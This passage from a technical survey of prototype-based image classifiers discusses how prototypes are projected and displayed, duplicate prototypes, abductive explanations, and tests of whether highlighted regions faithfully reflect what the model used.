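
Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore can't change if the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ.

With 10 prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 22% of its distance from the image's nearest patch, and a prototype of another class by slightly less than 18%. Δ is then 8.1, so the theorem covers only images with a lead of at least 16.2. The bound is very loose. When δ is close to zero, the prototypes hardly move and the scores would barely change, but the required lead is still 13.9. The condition on the weights doesn't hold at the first projection, because the weights to other classes are still −0.5.

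The theorem supports the intuition that small moves do little harm, but a designer can't use it to determine whether a particular projection was harmless. The designer can easily check this by measuring accuracy before and after projection, and by recording how far each prototype moved compared with the usual distance between neighbouring patches.

The third stage, which pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. This stage changes neither the encoder nor the prototypes, so the crops remain valid. If the designer then returns to the first stage, the prototypes move off their patches and must be projected again.

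### From a grid cell to a rectangle

Projection identifies a photograph and a cell in its 7 × 7 grid, but a cell is a vector and has no outline in the photograph. Chen and colleagues obtain the crop as follows:

1. Pass the photograph through the trained network and take the prototype's activation map.
2. Enlarge the map to 224 × 224 values by interpolation (upsampling).
3. Find the 95th percentile of these values, which separates the highest 5% from the rest.
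4. Cut out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above that value.

Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5% is about 2,509 pixels, or nearly two and a half cells. If these pixels formed a square, it would be about 50 pixels wide.

In practice the crop is often larger. Suppose a single interior cell has a score of 1, all the others have 0, and the interpolation is bilinear (a weighted average of the four nearest cells). The top 5% then forms a roughly circular area, and the pixels at its edge have only 13% of the peak value. Even in this simple case, the rectangle around the area is 56 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the cell it represents. If the prototype also responds to a second place, such as the other wing, the rectangle has to include everything in between.

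The threshold is also relative. Five per cent of the pixels always qualify, however low the scores are, so the procedure draws an equally neat box on a photograph that does not contain the part. A box on a test image therefore needs its similarity score beside it. Even then, the score may depend on what is outside the box, because a cell's receptive field can cover nearly the whole photograph.

How much of the bird a patch shows also depends on the bird's size in the photograph. Chen and colleagues first cropped the photographs to the birds, using boxes supplied with the collection, so a 50-pixel square covers about a fifth of the bird's width or height. In an uncropped photograph the bird is smaller, so the same square contains more of the bird and its surroundings. ProtoPNets with three different encoders reached 72.7 to 75.7% accuracy on uncropped photographs and 78.0 to 80.2% on cropped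 ones.

### Reading the woodpecker example

The display for the red-bellied woodpecker has one row for each prototype. Each row contains the test photograph with a box around the best match, the crop that represents the prototype, the activation map laid over the test photograph, and the similarity score. The crop and the box both come from the procedure above. The network compares the prototype with its source photograph, where it matches one cell exactly, to get the crop, and with the test photograph to get the box.

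At the starting weight of 1, the head and wing prototypes (6.499 and 4.392) together add 10.891 points to the species' total, and the species' other eight prototypes add their own points.

A row for one species can't show why the classifier chose that species, because the test bird's head also resembles the heads of other woodpeckers to some degree. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against that of the Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Showing the runner-up's rows next to the winner's is more informative than adding more rows for the winner alone.

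### Showing the best match without projection

A designer can also leave the learned vector unchanged and display the training patch that matches it best. Saralajew and colleagues did this in 2019 for the ImageNet version of their Classification-by-Components network. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 encoder and kept it frozen. They created 5,000 initial components in latent space by encoding the centre of five photographs from each of the 1,000 classes. Training then adjusted the components and the reasoning probabilities.

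A component of 2 × 2 cells fits into a 7 × 7 grid at 36 positions, and the network keeps only the highest detection value among them. To display a component after training, the researchers found the training-set patch with the highest detection value and cropped the corresponding area. The model's top-5 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes, was 82.4%, close to the 82.8% of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The method can therefore handle 1,000 classes, but the researchers didn't tune the settings, so how accurate it could become is unknown.

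The crops show that classes share components. The component with the second-highest positive reasoning probability for the dalmatian also counts in favour of the giant panda. The dalmatian's fifth component began as a patch of an English setter and is also important for the hyena and the snow leopard. A component's starting photograph and the class of the photograph in its crop are therefore poor guides to its final role. A viewer who sees a dalmatian's coat in an explanation for a panda needs to know that the component does not belong to any class.

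Projection has become less common in recent designs. Saralajew and colleagues (2024) list 14 prototype classifiers, including their own, and eight of these project their prototypes. PIP-Net and their own model do not. In PIP-Net, a component is one of the numbers the encoder produces for each cell, so there is no separate vector to project. The usual display is the ten training patches where that number is highest.

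Projection makes the prototype equal to the crop's latent patch, but moving the prototype there may change the classifier. Without projection, the classifier is unchanged, but even the best-matching patch may be some distance from the component. Every component has a best match, even if it is a weak one, so the crop should be shown with its similarity score. A low score means that no training patch shows the component well.

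### One patch or several

A single crop of a bird's head shows colour, shape, texture and background, so a viewer can't tell which of these matter. Several crops narrow this down, because the viewer can look for what they have in common.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, built this idea into the classifier. Their method, ProtoConcepts, replaces the prototype vector with a ball in latent space, which has a centre c and a size r that training adjusts. If d is the distance from a latent patch to the centre, the similarity score is

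min( log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), log((r + 1)/(r + ε)) )

The score rises as the patch approaches the centre, until d² equals r, and then stays constant. All patches inside the ball have the same score, so every training patch inside it is an equally good picture of the prototype. The model needs no projection, and the display shows several of these patches.

A ball is useful only if it contains training patches. ProtoPNet's cluster term draws each photograph to only one prototype, so Ma and colleagues draw it to the k nearest prototypes of its class. Another term, the sum of r² over all the balls, keeps the balls small so that the patches in each one have something in common. The researchers remove any ball that is still empty after training.

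The size of the balls needs care. The researchers tested it with ProtoPool, a variant of ProtoPNet in which species share 202 prototypes:

| Starting size r | Balls with at least one training patch | Accuracy before removing empty balls | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 61 | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| 4.5 | 188 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 5.0 | 202 | 85.2% | 85.0% |

With the smallest balls, most prototypes had no picture, but the model still relied on them, so removing them reduced accuracy. With balls that are too large, the patches can be too varied to suggest a common meaning. The last row of the table shows that accuracy can't reveal this second problem. When Ma and colleagues added balls to the original ProtoPNet, its accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the single-patch version's.

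Ma and colleagues give the male ruby-throated hummingbird as an example. ProtoPNet's crop shows a red throat, which distinguishes the male from the female, so the prototype seems to represent the throat. But the ball in the new model also contains birds with grey throats, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it represents something broader, the grey head and the transition to the white breast. The two displays come from separately trained models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the original prototype had the broader meaning, but it shows how easily a viewer could draw too narrow a conclusion from a single crop.

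A designer can also produce several crops for an ordinary ProtoPNet by listing the training patches nearest to each prototype. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. A prototype whose nearest patches came from a mixture of species usually represented background, and Chen and colleagues could remove it automatically. Unlike the patches in a ball, these patches have different scores, so the display should include each patch's score.

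### When several prototypes are the same photograph

The ten prototypes of a class should show different things, but ProtoPNet's loss doesn't require this. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the QuickDraw sketches to compare it with ProtoVAE. Its ten lion prototypes came from only two training images, five from each, and one of those images was uninformative. In one example, the three prototypes most similar to a sketch of an apple all belonged to the lion class. The model was 58.7% accurate, while a plain classifier with the same encoder reached 86.7%. That encoder had only three convolutional layers, so the result doesn't show how often duplicates occur with the larger encoders used for bird images.

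The designer can easily find exact duplicates by recording the photograph, row and column that projection selected for each prototype and looking for repeats. Two prototypes from the same photograph may be legitimate if they come from different cells, such as one over the head and one over a foot. Crops from neighbouring cells need a closer look, because two crops 56 pixels wide with centres 32 pixels apart share almost half of their width.

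Duplicate prototypes make an explanation look better supported than it is. Prototypes projected onto the same patch become identical vectors, so they have the same score for every image. The designer can merge them and add up their weights without changing any prediction. Five duplicates with a weight of 1 each then appear as one row with a weight of 5, instead of five rows that look like separate pieces of evidence.

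In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute these duplicates to neural collapse, an effect that other researchers have described in ordinary classifiers. If training continues long after a network classifies its training images correctly, the vectors of each class move closer to their average. Jia and colleagues argue that the latent patches of a class converge towards one point in the same way, and that all of the class's prototypes follow them.

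They call collapse "a geometric inevitability", which seems too strong. Their argument concerns the limit of very long training, and ProtoPNet's woodpecker prototypes still matched different parts of the bird. The full argument would also require background patches to end up at the same point as the bird's head, although ProtoPNet needs only one matching patch per prototype. Still, the loss does push prototypes together. Every prototype adds to its class's score, so each one can reduce the loss by moving towards the most distinctive part, even if another prototype is already there.

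Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes identical prototypes impossible. The prototypes of a class are the columns of a matrix U that must satisfy UᵀU = I, where I is the identity matrix. Every column then has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Matrices that satisfy this condition form the Stiefel manifold. An ordinary training step would leave this set, so AMP restricts each step to directions along it and then corrects the matrix to satisfy the condition exactly. ProtoVAE only penalises departures from a similar condition, and other terms in its loss can outweigh the penalty.

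The score of a class in AMP is

Σₖ σₖ · max over patches f of (uₖᵀf)²

where uₖ is the k-th column of U and σₖ is its weight, which can't be negative. Training subtracts a small amount from every σₖ at each step and sets it to zero if it would become negative. This removes columns that a class doesn't need. Each class starts with ten, and most bird photographs end up using three.

Two vectors that are perpendicular in latent space can still respond to the same part of the photograph, such as the head. Jia and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss. One concentrates each column's activation map in a small area, and the other penalises overlap between the maps of different columns.

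With a ResNet-50 encoder, AMP was 88.4% accurate on birds, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet. Without the Stiefel condition, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2%, and its score for how consistently each prototype matches the same part of a bird fell from 76.8 to 65.0. The condition therefore improved both the classifier and its explanations in these experiments.

AMP displays the patch from the same class with the largest value of (uₖᵀf)², rather than projecting its columns onto training patches. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch whose features point in the opposite direction along uₖ can score just as highly. The crop and the matching area of the test image could therefore point in opposite directions along uₖ in the encoder's feature space. Showing the sign of uₖᵀf for both would reveal such cases.

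### A crop needs its weight beside it

A crop, like a decoded prototype, doesn't show how the classifier uses the prototype. The most extreme example is the ImageNet model of Saralajew and colleagues, which has 5,000 components. For an average class, only 5.2 components had a positive reasoning probability above 0.75, while 2,781.8 had a negative reasoning probability above 0.75, so the absence of more than half the components counts strongly in favour of the class.

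Training produced this pattern. The researchers started each class with five strongly positive components, about as many as it had at the end. But their starting formula kept every negative probability below 0.19, so training must have raised the nearly 2,800 negative probabilities that ended up strong. The researchers suspect that the model uses absence to classify roughly and presence to make fine adjustments.

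The class score is an average over all the components that matter to the class, so about 2,787 strong components share the influence. Even if all five positive components went from fully absent to fully present, the score would change by at most 0.0025. The published display shows the ten components with the highest positive probabilities for each of three classes. These crops look convincing, with spots for the dalmatian, but they represent a tiny part of the calculation. The other 2,782 crops are too many to look through, so a display should at least include the total contribution from absence.

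Negative reasoning is easier to show when it involves only a few components. In their 2024 paper, Saralajew and colleagues explain a bird model's classification of a vermilion flycatcher by the presence of a pointed beak and the absence of a cardinal's broad beak. The crop of the cardinal's beak needs a label because it shows a part that the flycatcher does not have.

PIP-Net avoids this problem because its weights can't be negative, but they can be any size. The average weight is 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At these weights, a component with a similarity of 0.4 adds 5.6 points to the blue jay's score, and a green jay component must have a similarity of 0.65 to add as much. Someone who compared only the crops and similarities would expect the green jay to score higher. The display should show the similarity, the weight and their product for every crop, and sort the crops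 by the product.

### How many similarities are enough to fix the class

Even with weights, an explanation usually shows only the few prototypes with the highest scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues ask whether these are enough to determine the class in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025). An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's similarities to the prototypes that guarantees the prediction. Any other image for which these facts hold must receive the same class, whatever its other similarities.

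They illustrate the idea with an invented classifier that has two classes and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity in the image | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Class score | | 47 | 115 |

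The classifier chooses the royal penguin, and an explanation with only the top prototype would show the royal's beak. But another image could also have a similarity of 8 to that beak, with 6 to the emperor's beak and 7 to the neck patch. The emperor penguin would then win by 137 to 115. The royal's beak would still be the top prototype, so the explanation would be the same for both images and can't be the full reason for either prediction.

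To find a sufficient explanation, we can add prototypes from most to least similar and check the worst case each time. The royal penguin's beak has the highest similarity, 8. If we know only this, the other similarities can be anywhere from 0 to 8, and in the worst case the emperor penguin wins by 216 to 120. The neck patch is next, with a similarity of 3. The remaining three similarities can then be at most 3, and the royal penguin wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two similarities are enough. The neck patch is evidence against the royal penguin, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits how strong the other evidence can be.

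Soria and colleagues applied this procedure to trained ProtoPNets, which started with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed:

| Collection | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
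| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Showing only the ten most similar prototypes is therefore usually not enough, except on MNIST. Wrong predictions need longer explanations on average, so an unusually long explanation may be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

The researchers also tried to shorten the explanations by using the positions of the prototypes in latent space. If a patch is 1 unit from a head prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a wing prototype, then by the triangle inequality the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the wing prototype, so the patch can't match it well. One known similarity thus limits many others. The algorithm adds pairs of a patch and a prototype until the class is certain, then removes every pair it doesn't need. For correctly classified birds, it still needed 671 pairs on average. For wrongly classified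 birds, it needed all 98,000 (49 patches times 2,000 prototypes).

The guarantee covers every combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A list of 217 prototypes therefore means that a shorter list, chosen in this way, leaves some other class mathematically possible, not that 217 parts of a bird noticeably influenced the decision. Soria and colleagues accept that people can't make sense of such long explanations, and see this as evidence against the claim that these networks are easy to interpret.

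*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to classifiers that measure similarity differently. On birds, PIP-Net needed an average of 18 of its 768 components, compared with 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's number varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.

Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its final layer, where most weights are zero and none are negative. Most components therefore can't affect a given class. PIP-Net's similarities in each cell also add up to 1, so if one component has a similarity of 0.9, the others share the remaining 0.1. A designer who wants short explanations with a guarantee could adopt both features.

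A short explanation can still be poor. PIP-Net mistook a fish crow for a raven because a large weight outweighed a closer match. An abductive explanation of that prediction would correctly list similarities that guarantee "raven" given the model's weights, but it wouldn't show whether those weights are sensible.

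## Checking that the highlighted region is what the model used

Each crop in an explanation has to show the pixels that produced the score. ProtoPNet places each box by upsampling the prototype's activation map. A cell in that map usually has a receptive field much larger than the 32 × 32 pixels beneath it, so its score can depend on pixels outside the box. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the upsampled map as highlighting the part of the image that most resembles the prototype, which is usually inaccurate for this reason.

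### Which pixels a cell depends on

The square beneath each cell covers only 2% of the photograph, but the receptive field of a VGG-16 cell measures 212 × 212 pixels. Near the edge of the photograph, part of that field falls outside it. A corner cell's field contains only 122 × 122 real pixels (30% of the photograph), while the middle cell's contains the full 212 × 212 (90%). The average over all 49 cells is 52.5%. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) report the same figure in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, using an algorithm that traces the exact field of every neuron. The average is 70.4% for VGG-19, which has three more convolutional layers, and 100% for most other encoders in this literature.

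Carmichael and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the highlighted region can differ from the region the model used. Suppose we swap the rows and columns of the latent grid before comparing it with the prototypes. ProtoPNet passes on only each prototype's highest score, so every prediction stays the same. But a box that was at the lower left of the photograph now appears at the upper right, although the model still uses the same pixels.

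Convolutional networks keep spatial information roughly in place, and pixels near the middle of a feature-map cell's receptive field influence the cell through many more paths than pixels at the edge. Upsampling therefore gives a reasonable first guess at which pixels the model used, but nothing in the procedure checks that guess. The guess is weaker for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a vector, and uses attention layers to update every vector with information from all the others. After a few layers, the vector at the position of a bird's head may carry information from anywhere in the photograph.

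### Passing the score back layer by layer

A better map has to take the network's weights into account. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, proposed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which starts from a prototype's similarity score and distributes it backwards through the network until every pixel has a share:

1. **From the score to one cell.** The cell with the highest similarity receives the whole score, and the other 48 receive nothing.
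2. **From the cell to its channels.** The cell's vector has 128 numbers (channels). Each gets a share proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype in that channel and ε is a small constant.
3. **From the channels to the pixels.** Each neuron passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Inputs that lowered the neuron's output get nothing. A separate rule for the first layer allows for the range of possible pixel values.

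Suppose a cell has only three channels, with squared differences of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02. With ε = 0.0001, ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity of 3.71, of which the channels receive 76%, 20% and 4%. The first channel's share is 2.80. If its three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2, they receive 2.10, 0.70 and 0.

A weakness of the second step is that a channel near zero in both the cell and the prototype gets as large a share as one that is high in both, because it matches just as closely. The third step uses one of several possible rules, and other rules would give different maps.

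SmoothGrads, an older general-purpose method, starts from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradients vary erratically from pixel to pixel, so the method adds random noise to the image several times and averages the gradients over the copies. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, adapted it to prototypes as follows:

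1. Find the cell with the highest similarity and take its score as the output to explain.
2. Average the gradient of that score over ten noisy copies of the photograph, and multiply it by the pixel values.
3. Average over the three colour channels, drop the sign, and smooth the result over 5 × 5 pixels.
4. Keep the 2% of pixels with the highest values and crop the photograph to them.

Dropping the sign means that a pixel that lowers the similarity can appear as bright as one that raises it.

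### Deleting the pixels that a map marks as important

If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it marks as most important should lower the similarity sharply. Xu-Darme and colleagues paint the top a% of the pixels black and compute

τ(a) = similarity after deletion / similarity before deletion

at the same cell. They average τ over deletions from 0 to 2% of the photograph, in steps of 0.1%. The result, the area under the deletion curve, is close to 0 for a faithful map and close to 1 for a map that marks irrelevant pixels. They stop at 2% because larger deletions produce images unlike anything in the training data, as they explain in a longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). The similarity could then fall for that reason alone.

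The researchers also scored a map of random values as a baseline. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related classifier in which the prototypes decide which way an image goes at each fork of a decision tree. In each entry, the first number is the average for prototypes in their own training photographs and the second is for the matching patches in test photographs:

| Model and encoder | Photographs | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
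|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | birds, cropped | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | birds, cropped | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

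Upsampling is less faithful than both alternatives in every setting. For ProtoTree it is barely better than random. The differences are small on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the picture, so even an imprecise map is likely to land on it.

Comparing the numbers within a row is safer than comparing them between rows, because the two models use different similarity formulas. A ProtoPNet prototype matches its own training photograph exactly, and the model's logarithmic formula is steepest at an exact match. If a deletion raises the squared distance from 0 to 0.001, the similarity drops from 9.21 to 6.81 and τ is 0.74. For a test patch with an initial squared distance of 0.3, the same increase gives a τ of 0.998. ProtoTree computes similarity as exp(−d²), which is flat near an exact match, so the same deletion gives a τ of 0.999 for a prototype. This difference is probably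 why even random deletions lower the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes so much, and part of why ProtoTree's numbers are so high.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also extended the deletions to 10%, using PRP, to estimate how large an area matters. For ProtoPNet prototypes with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the photograph removed 80% of the similarity on average. With VGG-19, or for ProtoTree, the same drop took about 7%. A small area evidently accounts for most of the score, even though every pixel can in principle affect a ResNet-50 cell. Carmichael and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such prototypes stand for the entire image. The area that matters may well be the size of a bird's head, but upsampling often puts the box somewhere else.

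### How a misplaced box suggests a bias or hides one

Suppose a prototype's score comes from the breast of a bird perched on a branch, but the box surrounds the branch instead, in both the prototype image and the test photograph. The viewer sees two branches side by side and wrongly concludes that the model recognises the species by its perch.

To find out how often this happens, Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines that come with the CUB collection. They counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it lay on the bird. The first number in each entry is the share of irrelevant prototypes, and the second is the share of irrelevant patches in test photographs:

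| Model and encoder | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10.0% / 16.6% | 11.3% / 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 1.4% / 8.0% | 0.9% / 6.1% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 8.7% / 14.5% |

Upsampling alone explains about a third of the prototypes that seemed to show background in ProtoPNet with VGG-19, and nearly all of those in ProtoTree. A designer who trusted the boxes might have removed a third of ProtoTree's prototypes to correct a bias the model did not have.

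The deletion test provides evidence that PRP is right. These numbers alone don't, because a map that always marked the bird would do even better. The 5% limit is also lenient, since a patch that is 90% branch still counts as relevant. The 10.0% of VGG-19 prototypes that remain off the bird under PRP may be real background prototypes.

A misplaced box can also hide a bias. In the 2021 paper, Gautam and colleagues put a small yellow square on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The trained ProtoPNet recognised 100% of the test stop signs that had the square and 6.5% of those that didn't. It had plainly learned the square, but in the upsampled maps only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to touch it. Removing those two lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which made the problem look nearly solved. But when they retrained the final layer, accuracy on these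 signs rose back to 88.8%, so the other eight prototypes must have contained information about the square too.

In a second version, only half of the training stop signs had the square. The upsampled maps again identified two prototypes, but this time removing them changed nothing. The PRP maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square, some more than others. No unaffected prototypes were left to keep, so the researchers instead used the PRP maps to find the training images with the square. Several clustering methods separated these images from the rest almost perfectly.

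### Keeping half the pixels, or adding them back

For ProtoVAE, Gautam and colleagues removed the least important half of the pixels, whereas the deletion test removes the most important ones. They then measured the average drop, which is the percentage fall in similarity, averaged over images and prototypes, with any rise counted as zero. A good map gives a low average drop because removing the pixels it marks as unimportant should not affect the similarity. The average drop on MNIST was 0.4% for ProtoVAE and 3.4% for ProtoPNet, and on CIFAR-10 it was 6.6% and 11.6%, respectively.

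These figures reflect differences between the maps as well as the models, because ProtoVAE's maps come from relevance propagation, while ProtoPNet's are coarse, upsampled maps. The MNIST test is also easy, because the researchers replaced the removed pixels with black and most of a digit image is already black. The test is harder on CIFAR-10, where they used random colours, and the gap is proportionally smaller.

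Another test starts from an image of random pixels and replaces them with the real ones, beginning with those the map ranks highest. The probability of the predicted class rises sooner with a better map. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's maps did worse than replacing the pixels in random order. This may be because real pixels added in random order spread over the whole digit and soon suggest its shape, whereas following an upsampled map fills in one solid block after another.

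The test can expose bad prototypes as well as bad maps. When Gautam and colleagues ran it on the stop signs in 2021 and recorded similarity instead of class probability, two prototypes already scored high on pure noise. A picture of such a prototype is meaningless even if the map locates it accurately.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test the viewer's natural assumption that a prototype's similarity score depends on what is inside the box. They find the most similar prototype for a test photograph and draw a box around the highest 10% of the upsampled map. Then they search, in 40 steps, for small changes to the pixels outside the box that lower the score as much as possible. If the box contained everything that affected the score, the search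 would fail.

They measure how far the box moves (one minus the area that the old and new boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together), how much the similarity falls, and how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one. They also record the accuracy before and after the change. All the models below use a ResNet-34 encoder and bird photographs:

| Model | Training | Box moves | Similarity falls | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before → after |
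|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | compensated | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | ordinary | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet | compensated | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | ordinary | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | compensated | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
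| ProtoTree | ordinary | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | compensated | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |

In the ordinary ProtoPNet, changes outside the box remove almost a quarter of the similarity. With a VGG-16 encoder, which has a smaller receptive field, they remove 7.0%. TesNet is much more stable even with the same encoder. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to TesNet's similarity formula, which projects a patch onto the prototype vector instead of measuring a distance.

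The compensated models had extra training to make the box better match the region the model uses. One technique covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, so the model can't rely on distant context. Another passes each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalises any change in the prototype's activation map, which adds about 40% to the training time. For ProtoPNet, covering rectangles alone reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%, so there seems to be little reason not to use it.

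The benchmark measures the worst case by searching for the most harmful change to the pixels outside the box. It shows that these pixels can change the score, but on an unaltered photograph they may contribute much less than this result suggests.

### Making the receptive field smaller

Carmichael and colleagues change the encoder so that the box can be correct by construction. Their model, PixPNet, uses a standard encoder cut off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and displays the exact receptive field of the best-matching cell. For a heat map, they paint each cell's score over its whole receptive field and keep the highest value where fields overlap.

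To test the maps, they add pixels to a random image in order of importance and record how many it takes to restore the original similarity. Fewer is better:

| Encoder and last layer kept | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels needed, receptive-field map | Pixels needed, upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
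| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The receptive-field map is better in every row, but models with smaller receptive fields are less accurate. Shrinking the field from 70.4% to 9.7% of the photograph (about 70 × 70 pixels) lowers accuracy by 4.8 points. The most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, has a receptive field of 100%, so its exact box is the entire photograph. The box also guarantees only that nothing outside it affected the score, and much of what is inside may not have affected it either.

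One of their results conflicts with the deletion tests. PRP restored the similarity faster than upsampling with a shortened ResNet-18, as we would expect, but more slowly with a shortened ResNet-50. PRP may be at a disadvantage because its channel rule is meant for squared distances, while PixPNet compares vectors by their angle, but this can't be the full explanation because PixPNet uses the same comparison with ResNet-18. How the methods rank evidently depends on the network, so a good result for PRP on one model doesn't justify skipping the test on another.

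PRP has nevertheless become more widely used. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 metrics, and visualise the prototypes of all three with PRP instead of upsampling. They also use one dataset to test whether a model relies on background, without depending on any map. They divide photographs of animals by colour so that the test images have different backgrounds from the training images. A model that relies on background should then lose accuracy.

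### Encoding each part alone

Cutting off layers doesn't solve the problem for vision transformers, because attention mixes all the patches from the first layer on. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much existing classifiers depend on this mixing. They took the regions that each classifier displays as its explanation and passed every region through the network without the rest of the image. They also retrained the last layers under this restriction, to see how much accuracy the classifiers could recover. In a further test, they replaced a region's pixels with the average colour and measured how much of its evidence remained. The results for four classifiers on birds were as follows:

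| Classifier | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, regions alone | After retraining | Evidence left without the region's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (with a transformer) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |

The last column undermines the explanations most. Painting over the displayed part still leaves between two thirds and five sixths of the evidence that these classifiers attribute to it.

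The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, since a network trained on whole images may do badly on fragments because they are unfamiliar. Tomczyk and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the loss as the share of the decision that comes from outside the displayed regions. PDiscoFormer recovers most of its accuracy with retraining, so the unfamiliarity of the fragments must explain much of its loss. ProtoViT's accuracy does not recover with retraining, partly because its displayed regions cover only 16% of the image.

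Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, has the restriction built in. It separates the object from the background, divides it into up to six parts, and encodes each part from its own patches only. It also encodes the parts in pairs, because some evidence lies in how two parts go together, and shows each pair's contribution separately. The class score is the exact sum of these contributions. The isolated version is 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the same model with full attention on birds, aircraft and cars. On birds, accuracy falls from 92.6% to 91.9%. The rank correlation between a part's reported contribution and the effect of removing that part is 0.94, against at most 0.34 for the other classifiers they tested.

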